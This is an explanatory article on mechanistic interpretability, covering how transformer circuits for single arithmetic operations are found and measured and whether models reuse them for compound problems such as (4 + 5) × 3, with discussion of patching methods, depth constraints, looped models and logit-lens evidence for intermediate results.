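# Testing Whether Compound Arithmetic Reuses Single-Operation Circuits

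## Arithmetic circuits in transformers and how they are found

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Given "4 + 5 =", a competent model puts most of that probability on 9. Some models can also complete "(4 + 5) × 3 =" with 27 without first writing out the 9. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have worked out in some detail how several open models handle problems with a single operation. A further question is whether models reuse the same machinery for compound arithmetic, meaning problems with two or more operations. Testing this means comparing circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task.

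### One pass of 4 + 5 =

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary; "4 + 5 =" gives four of them, one for each symbol. It turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the four vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, the Meta model behind much of the work on arithmetic, has 32. A layer adds to each vector and never overwrites it, which Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write as

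$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads contribute, and $m_i^l$ is what its MLP block contributes. The running total is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a channel that every component reads from and writes to. Because the contributions add up, a head in layer 2 can directly feed an MLP block in layer 20.

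Each layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 attention heads, which move information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of the + sign can receive information about the 4 but not the 5. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the = sign into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

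Given a prompt such as "4 + 5 =", Llama-3-8B computes the sum at the = sign, although it could in principle do so at the 5, where the 4 and the + are already available. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced this computation using two-number problems in all four operations. The first MLP block adds numerical properties to each number's representation at that number's position. Some of its neurons fire for numbers above 100, and others for numbers ending in 8. One attention head in layer 16 copies the first operand to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. All four operations use these three heads. To recover 90% of the model's performance, the circuit needs six heads in total for addition and 20 for multiplication. From layer 16 on, the MLP blocks at the last position write the answer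 to the residual stream. Simple classifiers trained to read the answer from the residual stream reached high accuracy only at that position and in those layers.

Other interventions locate the handover in the same place. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) blocked nearly all attention between positions, letting the last position attend to earlier ones only in layers 15 and 16. Llama-3-8B still correctly answered 85% of the two-number sums it had solved without the intervention. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) replaced the vector at the last position of a three-digit addition with the one from a different sum. The model never gave the other sum's answer when the replacement was made at layer 16 or earlier, but always did from layer 17 on.

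*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that attention modules, not MLPs, bring the operands to the last position, but that mostly only one of the two operands is visible in their output. The paper conjectures that the other arrives in a more implicit form.

### Heuristics or periodic features

There are two main accounts of what the MLP blocks at the last position do with the operands once they have them.

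Nikankin and colleagues argue that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than an adding procedure. Each important neuron fires for some pattern in the inputs and slightly raises the logits of answers that fit the pattern. One neuron in layer 24, for example, fires for subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. For 4 + 5, one neuron might fire for results below ten, another for odd results and a third for results that leave remainder 4 on division by 5. No single neuron identifies 9 as the answer, but all three raise its logit, so it ends up with the highest.

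Their evidence is causal as well as descriptive. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, are enough to keep performance high, and an automatic procedure sorted 91% of these into at least one heuristic type. When the team silenced all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from a baseline of 95%, and it fell less on problems that did not fit. The sorting is fairly generous, though, because a neuron qualifies if 60% of the problems that activate it most match the pattern. The team also drew up the list of patterns by eye, which they acknowledge introduces human bias.

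Kantamneni and Tegmark see a procedure. They find that models represent a number $a$ by a straight line plus a set of circles, which together make a kind of helix:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

Each circle works like a clock face with $T$ hours. On the ten-hour face, 4 is at 144 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees; adding the angles gives 324 degrees, the position of 9. The numbers 9 and 19 share a position on this face, but they have different positions on the 100-hour face and the straight line. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move both helices to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix of the sum, and MLP blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

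To check whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced an operand's real vector with its nine-term helix fit. The fit raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real vector. For multiplication by 1.5, the fit raised it by 5.2 and the real vector by 7.9, while a statistical compression that assumes no circles reached 6.7. The periodic account therefore has stronger support for the addition in (4 + 5) × 3 than for the multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and they found that the helix of the sum mattered less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models.

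The accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Both can describe a neuron that fires whenever a sum leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5, one as a heuristic and the other as a reading of the five-hour clock. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the last digit of a sum, its tens digit and whether it is even, and treats them as the features that Nikankin and colleagues had already found. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) isolates 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fire periodically and write to circles of the same period.

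Researchers still disagree about whether the pieces amount to an algorithm, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the literature into two camps on this question. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a larger and looser collection, and Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that their clock procedure "could be one method of an ensemble". A mixture of methods fits the evidence best, and the mixture may differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that networks trained from scratch to add single-token numbers can learn different strategies depending on the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training).

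### From patching to a circuit

To find out which components matter for 4 + 5 =, researchers compare two inputs. The clean input is the problem itself. The corrupted input has the same form and a different answer, such as 2 + 6 =. Activation patching then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on 2 + 6 = and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on 4 + 5 =, but replace the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the stored one.
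3. Measure how far the model's preference has moved from 9 towards 8.

A large shift means that the component carries information the answer depends on. Nikankin and colleagues score the shift by averaging the relative rise in the probability of 8 and the relative fall in the probability of 9, then averaging over many pairs of problems. Some studies patch in the opposite direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, put clean activations into a corrupted run and measure how much this restores the right answer.

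Patching needs a fresh run for every component, or for every edge if one wants the connections too. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards, already has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, showed that it identified circuits better than an automated search built on real patching, and much faster. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the estimate is

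$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted input, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the slope of the loss $L$ on the clean input $s$ with respect to what $v$ receives. The loss is a measure of how badly the model does, for instance the logit of 8 minus the logit of 9. In words, the score is the size of the change times the sensitivity to change. One run on the corrupted input and one forward and backward run on the clean input give the scores of all edges together.

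The weak spot is the slope. A loss can be flat around the clean input, so that small nudges do nothing, and still change a great deal once the whole activation is different. EAP then gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the slope over several points between the two inputs, a technique known as integrated gradients:

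$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the two inputs as vectors. With $m = 5$, the value they chose, the model runs on blends that lie one fifth of the way from 2 + 6 = to 4 + 5 =, then two fifths, and so on up to the clean problem. This method is called EAP-IG, and on six tasks in GPT-2 small, none of them addition, its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. EAP-IG is still an approximation, and circuits from real patching did clearly better on one of the six tasks, which involves filling in the right name. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP-IG also requires a corrupted input that lines up with the clean one, which is easy for 4 + 5 = and 2 + 6 = because they match token by token.

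All of these methods produce a ranking, so researchers must choose a cutoff for what belongs to the circuit. Li and Subramani, who include addition among their tasks, keep a fixed share of the top-ranked components and repeat the analysis for shares from 1% to 30%. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) instead looks for the smallest circuit that reaches 80% of the full model's performance. The choice affects comparisons between circuits, because a fixed share gives easy and hard tasks circuits of roughly the same size, while a performance target lets circuit size vary with the task.

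The size of the units also affects which circuit is found. The models Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts MLP neurons. Nikankin and colleagues treat the four operations as one circuit at the coarse level but as four at the level of neurons, since roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. The ranking method also affects the result. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and a rival method, relevance patching, on the same tasks, and the two circuits for a task shared on average only 23% of the components found in either. Because a circuit depends on the procedure used to find it, comparisons between tasks should hold that procedure fixed.

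### Measuring faithfulness

To test whether the top-ranked components suffice, which the ranking alone does not show, researchers let the circuit work normally and ablate everything outside it, that is, remove its contribution. They can set the outside activations to zero, to their mean over many problems, or to their values on the corrupted input. Zeros can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, so performance can collapse even if the ablated parts were unimportant. Means and corrupted values keep the activations in their usual range. Hanna and colleagues used corrupted values and expected means to give similar results. Li and Subramani used zeros, repeated their experiments with means and reached the same conclusions.

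Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives this treatment. In the version of Hanna and colleagues,

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $b$ is the full model's score on clean inputs, $b'$ its score on corrupted inputs and $m$ the score of the circuit on clean inputs with everything else corrupted. (This $m$ has nothing to do with the number of blends above.)

Let the score be the logit of the clean problem's answer minus the logit of the corrupted problem's answer, averaged over many additions. If the clean problem is 4 + 5 = and the corrupted one is 2 + 6 =, that is the logit of 9 minus the logit of 8. As a hypothetical example, suppose the full model scores 6 on clean inputs and −4 on corrupted ones, where the corrupted problem's answer is correct and gets the higher logit. A circuit that scores 5 then has a faithfulness of (5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.9. A circuit with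 no edges would score −4, which gives a faithfulness of 0. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit omits components that lower the score.

Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations for their arithmetic circuit, using mean ablation and a score based on the logit of the right answer. Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of problems solved by the full model that the reduced model also solves, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others. Several different circuits can reach the same faithfulness, so a high value does not show that a circuit is unique. Researchers can also measure cross-task faithfulness by running a circuit on a task other than its own.

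### Single tokens and solved problems

Nearly all of these studies use numbers that fit into one token, which for the Llama-3 models means whole numbers below 1,000. Each operand then occupies one position, clean and corrupted problems align token by token, and the model produces the whole answer in one step, so success can be measured with a single logit. If the answer took several tokens, the later tokens would depend on the earlier ones as well as on the problem.

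However, the findings may not carry over to Qwen and Gemma models, which split numbers into single digits and need some further mechanism to put them back together. Tokenization can even change how a model calculates. In the networks that *Convergent Evolution* trained from scratch, sums that spanned several tokens made circular number features emerge, because each output token was a sum modulo 1,000.

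Studies also tend to keep only problems that the model answers correctly. If the model does not output the right answer, patching cannot show which components produce it, and including wrong answers would mix in components that have nothing to do with correct calculation. This filter removes few easy sums, since Llama-3.1-8B solves 98% of two-number additions below 100 and GPT-J solves 80.5%. It can remove most of the harder problems. Mamidanna and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B solves only 30% of problems of the form A − B + C, and that their reduced version of the model reproduces just 31% of those correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B solves 98% of the same problems, and its reduced version reproduces 97% of those correct answers. They suspect that the weaker model has no consistent way of solving this kind of problem, in which case its correct answers may not share a circuit.

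## What counts as reusing a circuit

"Reuse" needs a more exact definition before any test can establish it. A circuit for 4 + 5 and a circuit for (4 + 5) × 3 can share most of their components and still calculate in different ways, or calculate in the same way without sharing any components.

Locational reuse means that the same components take part in both tasks. Functional reuse means that those components also perform the same operation on the same kind of variable. For example, an MLP block might turn 4 and 5 into 9 in both tasks. A shared representation format means that the model encodes a value the same way in both tasks, whichever components produced it. If the 9 that results from 4 + 5 has the same format as the 9 in 9 × 3, a component that can read one can read the other.

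### Hard cases

In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues found that head 0 in layer 12 of the small open model Pythia-1.4B raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "2" after "1". The same head also helps to form acronyms. Circuits for counting and for acronyms would both contain this head but use it for different functions, which is locational reuse without functional reuse. Heads with several roles may be the norm. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by hand and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

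A component can be active in two tasks but useful in only one. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares how GPT-2 Medium works out which person receives a gift with how it recalls the colour of an object from a list. In the gift task, three "inhibition heads" steer later heads away from the wrong name. These heads are also active in the colour task, but they attend to right and wrong colours alike, and replacing their output slightly improved the model's preference for the right answer. Forcing the three heads to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy from 49.6% to 81.5%. The heads could therefore inhibit wrong answers in the colour task, but they did not receive the signal needed to direct their attention to the wrong colours.

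Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, produced the opposite case, in which two sets of weights perform one function. They trained small networks, not transformers, to take four numbers and output two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They then searched for the weights that each sum needed. In one of the networks, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%, so the network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes sharing difficult, because a shared adder would need both pairs of numbers in the same format, and the weights that move a number also transform it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looks for a possible counterpart in language models, in the form of separate groups of neurons that each add one digit position.

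Circuits can also share an adder but deliver operands to it differently. The small transformer in *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), for example, uses the same adder whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or as variables. This is functional reuse of the adder, although the complete circuits differ. Anyone claiming reuse should therefore specify which part of the circuit is reused.

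A shared format does not guarantee reuse either. Gould and colleagues found that Pythia-1.4B represents "February" roughly as a part for "second in the sequence" plus a part for "month". They could take the first part from a Roman numeral, combine it with the second, and read off the right month. But the incrementing head did not always produce the next item when given these recombined vectors. Researchers can therefore read a value from a vector even when the model's own components cannot fully use it.

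### Four hypotheses about (4 + 5) × 3

Let $a$ be the addition circuit the model uses for 4 + 5, and $m$ the multiplication circuit it uses for 9 × 3. The model could handle the compound problem in four main ways.

- Chaining: the model computes $m(a(4,5),3)$. The addition circuit yields 9, and the multiplication circuit takes the 9 as an input.
- Duplicate circuits: the model computes $m_2(a(4,5),3)$, where $m_2$ is a second copy of the multiplier in later layers. The adder could equally be the part with a copy.
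- Direct computation: the model computes some function $h(4,5,3)$ without forming a 9.
- A mixture: the model uses different methods for different problems, or several at once.

Direct computation could be memorization. With operands below 100, a full table for problems of this form would have a million entries, compared with ten thousand for a single operation, so memorization is more plausible for small or common numbers. Direct computation could also be a set of heuristics that favour multiples of 3 and results between 20 and 30. Another route is to multiply first and compute 12 + 15. This never produces a 9 but still uses multiplication and addition, so the absence of a 9 does not by itself rule out reuse.

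The first three hypotheses make different predictions for the tests. The table assumes that the multiplier is the duplicated part.

| Test | Chaining | Duplicate multiplier | Direct computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for the intermediate result | A 9 appears, and changing it changes the answer | Same as chaining | No 9 affects the answer |
| Overlap | The compound circuit contains both single-operation circuits | It contains the addition circuit but little of the multiplication circuit | Mostly parts that read numbers or write answers |
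| Cross-task faithfulness | The two circuits together solve the problem; neither does so alone | The two together get as far as 9 | The two together fail |
| Ablation transfer | Ablating either circuit destroys the answer | Only ablating the addition circuit does | Damage comes only through shared input and output parts |
| Cross-task patching of the 8 from 2 + 6 | 27 becomes 24 | 27 becomes 24 | No systematic shift to 24 |
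| Shared-feature attribution | Features for the sum and for the product contribute in both settings | Only the features for the sum do | Features for a sum of 9 contribute nothing |
| Transplant | Both circuits work on the compound problem's inputs | Only the addition circuit does | Neither accounts for the answer |

These predictions describe ideal cases. Even perfect chaining gives an IoU well below 1 between the circuits for 4 + 5 and (4 + 5) × 3, because the compound circuit also contains the multiplier. Patching in an 8 shows that the model uses the sum, but not which multiplier uses it, so it cannot distinguish chaining from duplication. If the model takes the 12 + 15 route, the last column underestimates how much the tests would find, because the model would be using both operations in a different order.

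Under a mixture, some problems should give the results in one column and others the results in another, so averages hide the pattern. Suppose ablating the addition circuit halves accuracy on compound problems. Half of the problems may depend on that circuit completely, or all of them may depend on it in part. Only results for individual problems can distinguish these cases.

### The depth constraint

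For 4 + 5 + 6, chaining would mean computing $a(a(4,5),6)$, with the same adder used twice. A standard transformer cannot do this in one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces one token:

1. The MLP block in layer L writes the 9 to the residual stream.
2. The model goes on to layer L + 1, then L + 2, and so on to the last layer. Only these later layers can read the 9.
3. To add the 6, the model needs an adder that receives both 9 and 6. The block in layer L has already run, and the pass never returns to it.
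4. Moving the 9 to a later position in the prompt does not help. Only a head above layer L can move it, so it arrives above layer L there too.

The model therefore needs a second adder in later layers, or a way of adding all three numbers at once.

The constraint applies only when one calculation needs the result of another. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so in (4 + 5) × (2 + 6) one adder could produce 9 at the first closing bracket and 8 at the second. Csordás and colleagues similarly point out that a transformer can reuse a multiplier in a × b + c × d but not in a × b × c.

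One trained model shows both duplication across layers and parallel work across positions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) examines a small transformer that finds paths through trees. The transformer works backwards from the goal, and heads in consecutive layers each climb one step, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 steps this way. The same heads work in parallel at other positions, starting from other points in the tree. The paper reports that this description does not fit the heads in two of the layers for every input.

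### What happens when a model needs the same step twice

The best evidence on repeated steps comes from two-hop questions, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", which require one stored fact to find another. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, set out three ways of answering. A model could memorise every complete answer, store each fact once and look things up twice with one function, or keep two functions, with the second in later layers. Each method has its own signature on new questions:

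- With memorised answers, the model can answer only questions it has seen.
- With two functions, it needs to have seen "Bob's mother" as a first step and "her boss" as a second step.
- With one function, it needs only to have seen each fact somewhere.

The methods also need different amounts of memory. Earlier work had found that transformers store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model that must store every fact twice should run out of room sooner. Johnston and colleagues trained transformers of up to 15 million parameters on facts about invented people, and the use of two functions best explained both memory use and performance on new questions. The two-bit estimate was imperfect, since they measured about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-step questions. They also could not find the intermediate person in these models using probes, which are classifiers trained to read a value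 from the activations. Some very small models kept memorising complete answers even though they would have performed better by combining facts.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a second copy may fail to develop. An eight-layer transformer was trained on every fact individually and on some of the facts in two-step questions. It could answer new two-step questions only if the second fact had appeared as a second step in training. On single facts, the lower layers found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to pass it to the output, not to look up a fact from an intermediate result. By analogy, training a model on 9 × 3 may not teach its later layers to multiply a 9 that the model has just computed.

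Having the copies in the right order is not enough. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an experiment that forced first facts into earlier layers than second facts, and the model still failed to connect them. Scale has helped only a little so far. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), eight-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens answered about 50% of very simple two-hop questions correctly, where guessing would give 33.3%.

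These results only partly carry over to arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B solves nearly all problems of the form A − B + C, so it has some good way of handling two dependent steps or avoiding them. A second adder may also be easier to learn than a second store of facts, because one adder works for many pairs of numbers, while each fact must be stored separately.

### Writing the steps out

This constraint doesn't apply across passes. If the model first writes "4 + 5 = 9", the next pass starts again at the first layer, with the 9 in the same format as any other 9 in a prompt. The model can then compute 9 × 3 with its usual multiplication circuit, or 9 + 6 with the adder it just used.

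The memory measurements fit this explanation. When Johnston and colleagues let their models write out the intermediate person, the models stored more than the two-function account allows, and close to the amount expected if they stored each fact once. Reuse in written-out arithmetic is therefore easy to explain, and finding it there is not evidence of reuse in a single pass. An experiment on one-pass calculation has to make the model produce 27 as its next token, without writing 9 first.

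### Looped models

A looped transformer removes the constraint within a pass. *Inside the Loop* (2026) describes how the model runs a block of layers, feeds the result back to the start of the block and runs the same weights again. A 9 from the first loop can then reach the same adder in the second. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four, it learned to answer the two-step questions it had previously failed.

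Looping makes locational reuse automatic, but functional reuse still depends on the format of the intermediate result. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two loops on two-hop questions. It reached 71.1% on new combinations of facts it had seen in two-hop questions, but only 8.3% on combinations of facts it had seen only individually. In both cases the intermediate entity was almost perfectly readable after the first loop, but its vector only weakly resembled the one the model uses for the same entity as an input token (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction). When they blended the two vectors in roughly equal parts between the loops, without further training, accuracy approached 100% on both kinds of question, so the second loop already had the facts it needed but had been receiving the intermediate result in a poor format.

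The same weights can also do different things in different loops. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports different patterns of progress across loops and examines whether the state that enters a loop selects what the layers compute. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that attention heads settle into a constant pattern of behaviour across repetitions. *Inside the Loop* tracks intermediate results to distinguish a repeated procedure from a block that imitates a deeper ordinary network. A repeated procedure should advance by a fixed number of steps in each loop, while the imitating block need not.

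### Which forms of reuse are possible in one pass

In a standard transformer, the existing adder can perform one of the two additions in 4 + 5 + 6, but not both in sequence. The parts that read the numbers can serve both additions, and a second adder can use the same format as the first. Full functional reuse is possible only when the additions do not depend on each other, as in (4 + 5) × (2 + 6).

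For different operations, the architecture allows full chaining if the addition circuit finishes before the multiplication circuit needs its result. This is difficult in Llama-3-8B because addition and multiplication share the heads in layers 15 and 16 that deliver the operands, and the MLP blocks that write the answer come after those heads. The usual addition circuit would produce a 9 too late for the heads to deliver it. Neurons that add also can't pass their result to neurons that multiply in the same MLP block, because all the neurons in a block work at the same time.

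If this map of the single-operation circuits is right, Llama-3-8B cannot run both in full, one after the other. It could add in the first of these MLP blocks and multiply in the later ones, if the later blocks can use the 9 in the format it arrives in. It could also add before layer 15 with different components, perhaps at the 5 or the closing bracket, so that the usual heads could carry the 9 to the components that usually multiply. We should therefore expect the tests to find at most partial reuse in this model.

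## Whether the model computes an intermediate result

Chaining and duplicate circuits both require the model to form a 9 between reading (4 + 5) × 3 and writing 27. If it never does, the circuit that handles 9 × 3 has no 9 to multiply. Looking for the 9 is therefore a sensible first test, and it is easy because it needs only stored activations, not a map of either circuit. A thorough search also covers 12 and 15, in case the model multiplies 4 and 5 by 3 before adding.

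### The logit lens and linear probes

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it came from the end. It takes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final vector into logits, and applies it to the vector $h^l$ after an earlier layer $l$:

$$\text{logits}^l = W_U\, h^l$$

If "9" has the highest logit after layer 18 and "27" after layer 24, the model seems to have added before it multiplied. The logit lens needs no training, but it detects only values that the model represents in the same format as its output.

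A linear probe can detect other formats. Researchers run the model on many problems of the form (A + B) × C, store the vector after layer $l$, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $k$ to predict the sum $z = A + B$:

$$\hat z = w^\top h^l + k$$

They then check the predictions on problems they did not use for fitting. A common score is R², the share of the variation in $z$ that the predictions account for.

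A probe with fitted weights may compute the intermediate result itself. Suppose the vector contains the two operands along separate directions, as $A\,u + B\,v$ plus other material. A probe with $w^\top u = w^\top v = 1$ that ignores the other material outputs A + B exactly, even though the model may only have copied the 4 and the 5 to the same place. This could plausibly happen in a real model, because the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found includes a straight line along which numbers increase. A probe can also approximate products when the numbers are small. If A and B are drawn independently from 1 to 9, the formula 5A + 5B − 25 accounts for 88% of the variation in A × B.

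One control is to train a second probe for a value that no sensible method would use, such as 4 + 3 in (4 + 5) × 3. If researchers can read this 7 as accurately as the 9 from 4 + 5, the first probe is probably combining the operands itself. Even if the model computed the 9, it could be a by-product that no later component uses. To find out, researchers have to change the model's representation of the 9 and see what happens to the answer.

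### Intermediate results in short expressions

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) applies both methods to expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3 =. The expressions have three operands from 1 to 9 and combine addition or subtraction with multiplication or division, with or without brackets. The only model tested, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, solved 4,401 of the 8,547 problems, and the paper analyses only those.

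The intermediate result was the lens's top token at some layer in 2,799 of the solved problems, or 63.6%. In 2 + 3 × 3, for example, the intermediate result is 9 and the final answer is 11. It appeared as the top token between layers 16 and 27, most often around layers 18 and 19. It always became the top token after an MLP block, not after attention, which fits the roles of MLPs and attention in single-operation circuits.

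The linear probe, by contrast, already had a high R² after the first layer. This is weak evidence of calculation, because a probe could score well from the operands alone. The lens result is more convincing, since copying a 2 and two 3s to the last position would not by itself make 9 the top token. Some of the hits could still be copies, though. In 2 + 3 × 1, for instance, the intermediate result 3 is already in the prompt.

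The team also set the attention output of one layer at a time to zero. Zeroing the first layer's output made 95.7% of the answers wrong, and zeroing the second's made 42.2% wrong. Removing attention also made intermediate results appear less often under the lens, although the paper's text and figure caption differ on which layers matter most. Attention delivers the operands, so removing it can damage the intermediate result and the answer separately. The experiment therefore does not show that the answer depends on the intermediate result.

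Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also tested the order of operations. They swapped selected dimensions between the vectors at the two operators, trying to make the model calculate from left to right and answer 15 instead of 11. This changed the top answer in several cases, but some success was likely because they had chosen the dimensions by how much each one raised the wrong answer. They also trained a classifier to tell whether the model should evaluate an operator first or second, and it was right every time on the test problems. At the first operator, the classifier can only have used what comes before, such as an opening bracket, because attention does not reach later symbols.

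Results from a larger model are similar. *Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on problems that include expressions like 3 + (6 − 2). The team read vectors with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a run on another prompt and lets the rest of the model decode it. The other prompt was an expression made of zeros, so any nonzero number in the output had to come from the inserted vector. At the last position, both the intermediate and the final result became readable from about layer 31 of 48.

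The expressions fell into three groups. In one, the intermediate result faded as the final result grew stronger, and Li and colleagues conclude that later MLP blocks turn the intermediate result into the final one. Chaining would produce this timing, but the timing alone doesn't show that the intermediate result caused the final one. The other two groups followed different patterns, so the form of the expression seems to matter even within one model.

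### Compositional and direct routes

The lens found no top-ranked intermediate result in 36.4% of problems, so a model may sometimes skip that step. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studies this possibility across 18 tasks of the form $g(f(x))$, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish or giving the birth year of a film's director. Four of the tasks involve arithmetic: 2(x + 10), 2(x + 100), twice the remainder when x is divided by 20, and twice a number written out in words.

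The prompts contained ten worked examples and no instruction. For 2(x + 10), the model would see pairs such as 699 and 1418 and have to infer the rule before applying it to a new number. This differs from (4 + 5) × 3, where the operations are in the prompt.

To separate the routes, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the lens to Llama 3 (3B) at every layer and at every position from the new input onwards. They scored each intermediate value by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second and 1/10 for the tenth. They used the highest score among the intermediate values to measure how compositional the processing was. For 2(x + 10), they looked for 2x as well as x + 10, because the model could double first and then add 20. They left out problems in which two of the values began with the same token, so that a copied input would not count as an intermediate result.

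Most scores were extreme, with 82% of examples scoring either at least 0.5 or less than 0.1. The antonym was detectable before the Spanish word in nearly every antonym problem, while the director was detectable in almost no film problems. In the arithmetic tasks, whether an intermediate value was detectable depended on whether the model had to add 10 or 100, although the calculation has the same structure. Scores within 2(x + 100) were spread fairly evenly. The model may therefore use a mixture of methods for arithmetic, perhaps even within a single type of problem. The remainder task was excluded because the model solved too few problems.

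Across tasks, the compositional score was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so direct processing was not simply a sign of failure. Intermediate values were also readable in many problems that the model got wrong.

The geometry of the model's vocabulary did predict whether an intermediate value appeared. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector that, when added to the input vector of x, would approximate the output vector of $g(f(x))$. They fitted it on 100 examples and measured on the rest how closely the sum's direction matched that of the output vector. The closer the match, the less the model showed an intermediate value (r² = 0.65), and four other models gave similar correlations. A possible explanation is that training has turned some two-step functions into single steps. However, the correlation for Llama 3 (3B) rests on twelve tasks, only three of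 which are arithmetic.

They also tested whether the intermediate values affect the answer by taking a vector from one task and inserting it into another that shares a step. If a vector from an antonym-to-German problem carries the antonym, then inserting it into an antonym-to-Spanish problem should favour the Spanish translation of that antonym. It did, but it also favoured the German translation about as much.

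For arithmetic, Khandelwal and Pavlick moved vectors from 2(x + 10) into 2(x + 100). Suppose x = 5 in the first problem and x = 7 in the second, so the answers are 30 and 214. The intervention mainly weakened the answer corresponding to 214 and strengthened the one corresponding to 30. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the vector may have contained only the finished answer. But the result would also have been 30 if the vector had contained 15 and the second run had doubled it, so the experiment cannot distinguish these two possibilities. It gives little support to a shared 2x, which would have led to 10 + 200 = 210.

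### Values the lens misses

A low lens score can also mean that the value is present in another format. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the lens with linear probes on sums of three and four large numbers. Its main model, Qwen3-4B, has 36 layers and writes its answers one digit at a time. Up to layer 23, neither method could read the correct next digit much better than chance. Between layers 24 and 29, probes read it with over 80% accuracy, while the lens still did poorly and caught up only from layer 30.

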